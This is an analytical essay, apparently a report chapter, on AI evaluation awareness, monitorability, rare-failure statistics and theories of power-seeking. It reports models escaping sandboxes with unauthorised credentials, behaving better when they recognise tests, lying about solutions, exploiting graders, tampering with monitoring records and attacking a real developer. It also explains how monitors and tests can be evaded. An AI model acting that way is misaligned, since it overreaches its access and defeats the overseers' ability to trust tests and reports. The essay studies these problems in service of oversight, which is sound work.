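These percentages don't measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. A model that suspects a test 96 per cent of the time in both settings cannot tell them apart, and if suspicion makes it behave well, it will behave well in real use too. The danger comes from a difference between the two rates, so a model that suspected a test in half of all tests but almost never in real use would be more worrying than one that suspected a test everywhere.

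### Whether recognition grows with size

A few studies have measured that difference directly in open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 of these models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the models' adjustable numbers).

The researchers used a linear probe. They gave a model pairs of prompts, one resembling a test and one resembling ordinary use, and recorded its internal activity at each layer of the network. They subtracted the average activity for one kind of prompt from the average for the other to get a direction in the space of possible activity. They then measured how far the activity for new prompts lay along that direction. If these scores separate the two kinds of prompt, the model's activity contains information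 about which kind it was given.

The usual measure of separation, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Chaudhary and colleagues took the best layer in each model and found that the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 grew with model size as a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplied the distance by the same factor. They suggested using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

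That claim is too strong. The distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5, so a growing power law must break down at some model size. Larger models also usually have more layers, so a search for the best layer is more likely to find a high score by luck. The researchers also left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the power law, saying those models might have seen test material during training.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the exercise with Qwen included and more sizes from some families. He also asked each model outright whether 400 prompts came from tests or from real use. Two checks for simple memorisation of the test material found no sign of it. The results for two families were:

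| Family | Parameters (billions) | Internal signal (AUROC) | Share of correct answers when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.507 |

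As model size increased, the signal went up and down in the Qwen family and fell in the Gemma family, where results for the largest model were little better than chance. The signal was strongest in the last layers of smaller models and in earlier layers of larger ones. Manek cautiously suggests that smaller models may rely on surface cues while larger ones represent the context more abstractly.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, reached a similar view by other methods. In six models of up to about 14 billion parameters, the smaller ones recognised tests by the prompt's format, while the larger ones often did so by reasoning about the situation. If this holds more widely, test designers who want to fool large models would have to make the whole situation plausible, including the replies a model gets from its tools, as well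 as tidying up the format.

All these models are far smaller and weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and size is only one source of capability. Training may matter more. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker described an experiment in training a model not to scheme. The researchers removed every example that showed evaluation awareness from the first-stage training material, yet the awareness still rose over a short training run. The speaker expects the same result for anyone who trains modern models by rewarding success on tasks. So there is fairly good evidence that newer leading models recognise tests more often, but only weak evidence for a general law that recognition increases with size.

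### Why Anthropic's sandbox figures fell

One prominent result seems to count against the whole argument. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it without authorisation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 was also more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it had become better at finding security flaws.

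The 3.1 per cent is compatible with the 45 per cent that UK AISI measured in the same model. Anthropic measured a tendency, whereas UK AISI measured ability by telling the model to try to get out. The fall from 39 per cent is harder to explain. Better training may have removed most of the tendency, or the model may now recognise the test and restrain itself. Karnofsky's characters faced the same problem with their chart of declining incidents. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of training or because of evaluation awareness. After an incident in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer during a test, both found it the most aggressive model they had examined.

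Recognising tests could explain the whole fall in rule-breaking to 3.1 per cent only if Mythos 5.2 took about 92 per cent of the scenarios for tests. This rough calculation assumes that training changed nothing, so that the model still breaks the rules in 39 per cent of the scenarios it takes for real, and that it never breaks them in those it takes for tests. If Mythos 5 had already been restraining itself in some scenarios, the share would have to be even higher.

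Anthropic's internal measure of 43 per cent is far too low for test recognition to explain the whole fall, since it would bring the rate of rule-breaking down only to about 22 per cent. UK AISI's 96 per cent would be enough, but only if a passing thought about tests stops the behaviour. The figures also come from different sets of scenarios, and Anthropic's measure may miss weaker influences. Opus 5.5 broke the rules about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although it scored lower on internal awareness (36 per cent against 43). Overall, training probably accounts for a good part of the fall, but the published figures cannot rule out a large contribution from test recognition.

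### Telling the two explanations apart

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model was placed in a honeypot, a staged situation that offers a chance to misbehave, in this case by taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without any hint, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

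The results give some support to both explanations. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the hint, which is consistent with training having improved it. But the hint removed about four-fifths of the remaining cheating, so the newer model does adjust to what it believes about the situation. It may also have recognised some of the tests without a hint. If so, it would cheat more than 34 per cent of the time in situations it believed were real. peralice, who did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 lied about its solutions and exploited weaknesses in grading about as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 improved mainly in honeypots that it could recognise.

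An experiment at OpenAI had a different result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to comparable warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised performance substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

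This evidence suggests that a model can recognise a test and look worse as a result, because it misunderstands what the testers want. That eases the worry that tests make models look better than they are, but it is also evidence that a model's performance depends on its guesses about the testers. Part of the measured gap between tests and real use could also come from grading errors. If human or automated graders miss more failures in real use than in tests, real use will look safer than it is.

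Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested by steering its internal activity. They find the direction in that activity that goes with recognising a test, then push the activity along or against it while the model works. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes such an experiment on several open reasoning models. Awareness significantly affected their behaviour on safety tasks, and the effect differed from model to model. Singh and Chaudhary combined this kind of steering with removing signs of testing from the prompts, which changed the models' behaviour in about 71 per cent of 200 cases, more than either method did alone.

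To apply the experiment to the sandbox, the researchers would suppress Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests and count the violations again. If the rate climbed back towards 39 per cent, the model's recognition of tests would explain most of the drop, and if it stayed near 3 per cent, training would explain it. The researchers would also need to push the model's internal activity in an unrelated direction for comparison, because the disturbance alone might confuse the model into breaking rules.

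A model's written remarks about tests are less helpful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the July incident, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Some of its apparent evaluation awareness may therefore have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised deserves less weight.

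The two explanations can also both be true. Training rewards good behaviour in artificial situations, so a model could learn both to behave well and to notice when a situation is artificial. Only the first lesson is sure to carry over to real use. Anthropic wants its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and if it succeeds, it will no longer matter whether they recognise a test. cheema complains that the company has not published the numbers needed to judge how close it is to that goal.

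### Where monitors still work

Monitors that read written reasoning are still the most useful tool. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that these monitors outperformed those that see only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Models that wrote longer reasoning were typically easier to monitor. UK AISI's results are consistent with these findings. The institute still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

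Companies have reported the decline too. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. Some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity or to weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases, however, their written reasoning remained readable and revealed the interference, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully falsified its reasoning.

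Developers can regain some monitorability. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, they can replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The two can be equally capable, and the smaller one is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total. The paper also found that a weak monitor overseeing a strong agent caught more when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped.

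This matters for premise 2 because monitorability depends on how developers obtain capability, not only on how much they obtain. A company that runs a server agent could choose the slower model that writes out more of its reasoning, and pay the difference. It might not, because a competitor that chose the cheaper agent would have lower costs. The option may also disappear, since a model that can solve forty-minute problems without writing out its reasoning has less need to write at length.

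Tools that read internal activity could fill some of the gap. In the smallest Llama model that Manek examined, the probe separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's own answers were barely better than guesses. The model gave a usable answer only 60 per cent of the time, which makes that comparison less certain. In Mythos 5, Anthropic's readings indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. An investigator who saw only the actions could easily have attributed them to incompetence.

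A probe can show that information is present in a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. Each probe is also built to detect something specific, so one for deceit would miss a sincere mistake. Simple probes are starting to appear in commercial monitoring, but Taylor and colleagues judged in May that more advanced methods were not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

### The search for undetected harm

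There is far less evidence about harm that has escaped notice. After incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for others. The scan found four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is some evidence against there being many undetected serious incidents, although a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The known incidents were also probably among the easier ones to find, since somebody had already noticed them. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement lasts eight weeks.

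UK AISI faced a similar difficulty when it counted how often models cheated in its evaluations. Its researchers revised their monitor several times and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. They still treat their counts as lower bounds. In the most extreme case, a model given an impossible task tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert, so detecting it did not require a sensitive monitor. Less obvious cheating would have been harder to include even in the test examples, because people could collect only the cheating they had recognised.

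## What a clean test shows about a rare or weak tendency

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on what the search could have found. When a medical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compare such trials, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions apply to an AI system that passes its tests. Tests can miss a drive to expand because it is rare and the testers ran too few trials, or because it is weak and they ran the wrong kind of trial.

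### Rare drives and weak drives

A drive is rare if it shows in only a small share of situations, or in few copies of a system, but it can still be strong. Suppose the server agent behaves perfectly except when two data centres fail on the same day, and then seizes every machine it can reach. If on average one trial in 10,000 contains a double failure, 10,000 trials have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and 30,000 trials have a 95 per cent chance. Testers can improve these odds by running more trials or putting more emergencies in them.

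A drive is weak if it counts for little when it conflicts with the system's other goals. Suppose an agent always prefers to have more servers, but values each extra one at 1 point, against 1,000 points for finishing a job on time. In a test where taking a server causes a delay that loses it 5 points, the agent leaves the server alone, and it will do so even if the test is repeated 10,000 times. The testers need a trial in which the agent can gain a lot by expanding, at little loss to its other goals, such as one with a hundred idle servers that it could keep without delaying a job or attracting a complaint. One such trial could be enough. If the testers then gradually increased the number of points the agent lost by taking servers, the loss at which it stopped would measure the strength of the drive.

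A model that recognises tests may leave a hundred free, unwatched servers alone because they look like a test. Ordinary use offers easy opportunities to expand that nobody staged, and it offers more of them as companies give agents wider access.

### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an AI system is misaligned after it passes a test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are misaligned, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned before testing. Suppose also that the test has no false alarms, so all 900 aligned systems pass. If the test catches 90 per cent of the misaligned systems, the other 10 pass too, and a system that passed has a 10 in 910 chance of being misaligned, or about 1.1 per cent. If the test catches only 20 per cent, 80 misaligned systems pass, and the chance is 80 in 980,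 or about 8.2 per cent.

In general, if π is the probability before the test and d is the share of misaligned systems that the test catches, the probability after a pass is π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π). With π at 10 per cent, this gives:

| Misaligned systems caught | Misaligned among those that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |
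| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 80 of 980 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

If premise 2 is true, developers move down this table with each generation of models. The record looks just as clean as each generation passes, but each pass is weaker evidence against misalignment. Developers who still assumed a detection rate of 90 per cent after it had fallen to 20 per cent would underestimate the chance of misalignment by a factor of more than seven.

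Repeating a poor test helps only if its misses are random. If each run independently catches a fifth of the misaligned systems, eleven passes in a row are slightly better evidence than one pass on the 90 per cent test. But the same 80 systems may pass every time, because their drive is too weak for the test to detect or because they recognise the test. The chance that a system that passes is misaligned then stays at 8.2 per cent, however often the test is repeated.

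### Ten thousand trials without an incident

Testers also want to know how often a rare drive could still appear even after a clean test. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a formula for this, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows because an event with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), of never occurring in n independent trials, and that chance is 5 per cent when np is about 3.

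A test with no incidents in 10,000 trials therefore puts an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the incident rate. At that rate, a billion actions by copies of an agent would produce 300,000 incidents.

The bound means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being lower. Their subject is self-driving cars, where a plausible target is one fatal event in ten billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles without a death, and when they wrote, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million. Manufacturers can instead release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle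 Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which safe operation on a small scale justifies the next, larger step.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Patients differ from one another, but copies of a model have the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to misbehave will tend to affect the others too. Suppose the testers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 100 times. If all copies react alike to each scenario, the testers have made only 100 independent observations. The upper bound is then 3 per cent, which allows 30 million incidents in a billion actions. The incidents may also come all at once, for instance when a software update reaches every copy on the same day.

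Conventional software has similar problems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a program's inputs can drift into a region that it handles badly and stay there, or how a first failure can corrupt its internal state and cause more. Assuming that test results are independent can then make an assessment far too optimistic. Salako and Zhao also found that in some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long clean run may only mean that conditions hardly changed, while a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster.

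### Forecasting failures that the tests did not contain

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more than an upper bound from a clean test. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt can have a small probability of producing a bad answer even if it has never done so. Jones and colleagues estimated this probability, p, for every test prompt and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

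Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four, with a hundredfold increase in prompts. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a one in 100 chance, and the worst of 100 million will have a one in ten chance.

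The forecasts were fairly accurate. In the experiments on misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, 86 per cent of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst prompt, across all the sizes tried, 72 per cent of forecasts came that close, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether some instructions from a business customer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. The predicted probability of the misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than the alternative, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may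 act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that such forecasts can fail if the tail of the scores doesn't follow the straight line the forecast assumes, or if real use includes a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. They propose training the model itself so that its failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. They acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

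Other researchers estimate small probabilities directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 random attempts. They need 10 to 20 times fewer samples when they steer a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for how much more likely it is than the original to produce each answer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with probabilities as low as one in a billion, but so far only in very small models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs only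 a model's responses, and have applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured excessively long answers to artificial prompts and warn that the results are not estimates of what happens in real use.

OpenAI's method is closer to real use. Researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which happened 21 times as often as predicted.

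After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. This let them rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies, so a new kind could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. The rule of three would have given a bound about seven times lower, but it assumes that auditors notice a single incident. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would be sure to notice a new kind only after ten examples, and they allowed for several new kinds at once. They add that old conversations may not give a new model a chance to use its new abilities. This is a serious gap in testing for weak drives to expand, because few past conversations gave a model access to resources such as a hundred idle servers.

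### Models that behave differently when tested

A forecast based on test results describes how the model behaves in tests. If a model restrains itself whenever it detects signs of a test, even its highest scores may be harmless, and extrapolating from them will predict more harmless behaviour. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but even identical prompts would not help if the model could distinguish the two settings by other signs. A test catches none of the systems that always detect it and behave well, so the last row of the table applies to them.

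*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If behaviour can depend on signs of testing, models with different aims can produce identical test results, so the results cannot show which model is being tested. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly announced an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. The proof shows that this is possible but does not estimate how many real models do it. Behavioural tests still catch models that misbehave openly, and simulations built from real conversations contain fewer signs of a test.

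### Evidence from outside the tests

Developers also know how they trained a system, and this can change the probability they start from. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use to make scans clearer. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the rate of serious reactions. But an older agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a calculation that starts from this knowledge lowers the bound to 0.11 per cent.

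Similarly, if a company had good reason to start from a 1 per cent chance of misalignment, a pass on even the test that catches only 20 per cent would leave about 0.8 per cent, which is less than the better test leaves from a start of 10 per cent. Training records can also raise the starting figure. If they showed that the company had rewarded its server agent for never running short of machines, 40 per cent might be fair, and a pass on the poor test would leave about 35 per cent. The record of earlier models is useful only if somebody would have noticed their faults. Doctors could see reactions to the old contrast agent, but a company learns little about its next model from a series of models that all passed the same poor test.

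Reading a model's internal activity provides a second test, which can catch misalignment that the first misses. Suppose it catches half of the misaligned systems that pass the 20 per cent test, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the aligned ones. A clean reading would lower the chance of misalignment from 8.2 to about 4.5 per cent, and a flag would raise it to about 47 per cent. Internal readings might also indicate whether the model represented the first test as real use. If it did, its good behaviour there deserves more weight.

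Zhao and colleagues combine prior knowledge with test results by taking the most pessimistic starting assumptions that fit what the assessors know. If assessors are 90 per cent sure before testing that the failure rate is practically zero, they need only about a quarter as many clean trials as under the rule of three to reach 95 per cent confidence in the same bound. For self-driving cars, such prior confidence could come from simple safety systems that stop the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods even though they cannot prove the learned driving software correct.

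Engineers could similarly put a hard limit on the server agent's allocation, using ordinary code that the agent cannot edit. They can check that code without knowing the agent's goals, and the limit works against both rare and weak drives. But it restricts only the resource it covers, so a cap on servers would not stop the agent from gaining influence over the people who set the cap.

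## What a drive to expand is, and why an AI might have one

A cap on servers works regardless of why the agent takes them. Most other precautions depend on the agent's reasons, since an agent that hoards servers out of habit needs a different remedy from one that has worked out how they could be useful to it. The reasons also matter for premise 1, that some AI systems will tend to expand beyond what people authorised. This tendency would be rare if only a strange goal could produce it, but developers should expect it by default if almost any goal could.

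### What counts as the drive

A drive to expand is a tendency to gain more resources, copies of itself or influence than an agent's task needs or its overseers allowed. Resources include money, computing power and access to accounts. An agent might exceed its limits once by accident, but one with the drive would do so again when similar opportunities came up. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so it covers an agent that sincerely overestimates its needs as well as one that schemes.

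Self-preservation is different from a drive to expand, although an agent can have both. An agent could resist being switched off without seeking copies of itself or more servers, or it could collect servers for years and then shut down without resisting. Omohundro also treated self-protection and resource acquisition as separate drives.

Growth that a user asked for doesn't count either. If the company tells its server agent to double capacity before a holiday sale, adding a thousand servers isn't a sign of a drive to expand. It would be a sign if the agent kept them after the sale, when neither the work nor the instructions called for them.

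Simple overreach is harder to distinguish from a drive to expand. An agent might borrow an administrator's password to finish a job that keeps failing. This is misaligned behaviour and could do serious damage, but the overreach ends with the job. If the agent keeps the password for later, or borrows one whenever it gets stuck, it has a tendency to gain access, which fits the definition.

Finally, an agent can expand without wanting to dominate anyone. Tarsney (2025) gives an example of harmless power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A group of friends is ordering pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents become at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. The server agent may have no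 interest in the company's other departments, but they can't use the machines it holds.

### Three hard cases

A backup copy is a borderline case between expansion and self-preservation. A nightly backup required by company policy is authorised. But an agent that stores a copy of itself with an outside provider on its own initiative has one more copy than anyone allowed, even if its only motive is protection. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains why such an agent might make more copies. Replication protects a system against damage, and spreading the copies over different places protects it better.

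Each additional copy adds less protection than the one before, but always adds some. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing them all is 10 per cent with one copy, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three. An agent that cared only about survival would have no reason to stop making copies if they had no downside, but even a small downside to each copy would give it one.

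When an agent keeps spare computing power as a precaution, it is hard to say how much the task needs. Suppose an idle server costs $10 a day and being one server short costs $2,000. An extra server is then worth keeping only if the company will need it on more than one day in 200. A prudent agent would release the server when demand became more predictable, or when the company said it would rather risk a shortage. An agent with a drive to expand would tend to keep it and find another justification. In the running example, the company had already approved a reserve, so the twenty extra servers exceed both limits.

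Asking for wider permissions gives people a chance to refuse, unlike taking access without asking. But administrators often approve requests without much thought. An agent that asked for access to another database every time it met a small obstacle could end up with far more access than any task needs, all of it authorised. This would count as a drive under the definition, which requires only that the expansion exceed what the task needs. Premise 1 is narrower because it concerns only unauthorised expansion. An agent could gain a great deal of influence with people's consent without satisfying premise 1, unless it had misled them to get that consent.

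### Where the drive could come from

The most direct source of a drive to expand is a final goal, where the agent wants servers for their own sake. A developer could create such a goal by accident when a resource is useful throughout training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and in environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

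An agent may also want resources as a means to something else. In an example from Self-Aware Systems, a robot whose goal is to play chess needs computing power to choose its moves and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of acquiring both. An agent needs some foresight to form such an instrumental goal, but its final goal can be entirely innocent.

A habit of expanding can form without foresight. Suppose the company penalised the server agent in training whenever customers had to wait, but never for leaving machines idle. Training would favour keeping a few more machines than needed, and the agent might go on doing so even where the spares had no use. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a less obvious way training could reward the wrong thing. If a system with misaligned goals behaves well only to avoid penalties,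 the rewards it earns may reinforce those goals. Because the system must already have such goals, this better explains how they could survive training than how they begin.

Language models could also pick up the drive from human text, which is full of people and companies that try to grow. A model can learn this behaviour without the evolutionary history that made humans seek power, which weakens the objection that AI systems lack that history. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model's values come mostly from the people whose texts it learned from, but concludes that this is reassuring, because human values are plural and check one another, whereas the usual scenarios assume a single overriding goal. Human text also contains a lot about sharing, modesty and the rule of law. Which part a model imitates probably depends on its later training and its role in a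 given task.

The company could partly distinguish these sources by experiment. If it made spare servers useless for the agent's work, an agent that wanted them as a means should stop collecting them once it understood the change. An agent with a final goal of owning servers would keep collecting them. A habit should also persist until further training weakened it. Imitated behaviour might vary with the role the agent was told to play, so that an agent acting as an ambitious executive took more servers than one acting as a careful civil servant.

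### Instrumental convergence

Of these sources, theorists have written most about the instrumental one, because it could affect systems with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not want anything people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

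Omohundro's version is stronger in that it covers sufficiently advanced systems of any design. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system with problematic objectives will by default have an incentive to seek it. Neither version depends on machines resembling people. Carlsmith takes more seriously the reply that developers who try to train this tendency out of AI systems, which evolution never tried to do with us, may not find it very hard.

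Bostrom's thesis moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of it often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

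Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth, and he would probably fail.

The five-premise argument doesn't need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit at the outset, because premise 1 requires only that some systems take somewhat more than people authorised. Premises 4 and 5 have to supply the rest. Refuting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore would not refute premise 1, but it would show how much premise 4 has to explain.

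### Two rooms and a shutdown state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the informal argument with theorems. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent is in one of a finite number of states at each step and chooses an action that leads to another state, possibly at random. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent collects each time it visits that state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest possible total.

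In their small example, the agent starts in a corridor with three exits. It can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it cannot come back. Each room has two places. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and if it visits the other, it must leave that place at the next step.

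Power in this theory is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which Turner and colleagues measure as an average over reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula removes R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

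Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in whichever place has the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's power there is 2/3. In the place on the left where it can settle, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is between the other two values because the agent can collect the second place's reward only every other step.

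The theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random, and considers every permutation of it, meaning every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one position offers everything that another does, apart from the labels on the states, then at least as many permutations give it more power as give it less. The proof pairs each permutation that gives the left-hand room more power with one that gives the right-hand room more, by swapping the rewards on the left with those of the corresponding places on the right. The right-hand room may also have more power under some further permutations because of its extra option, so it has more power at least as often as the left-hand room does. Under conditions that the example meets, the same reasoning shows that going right is optimal at least as often as going left.

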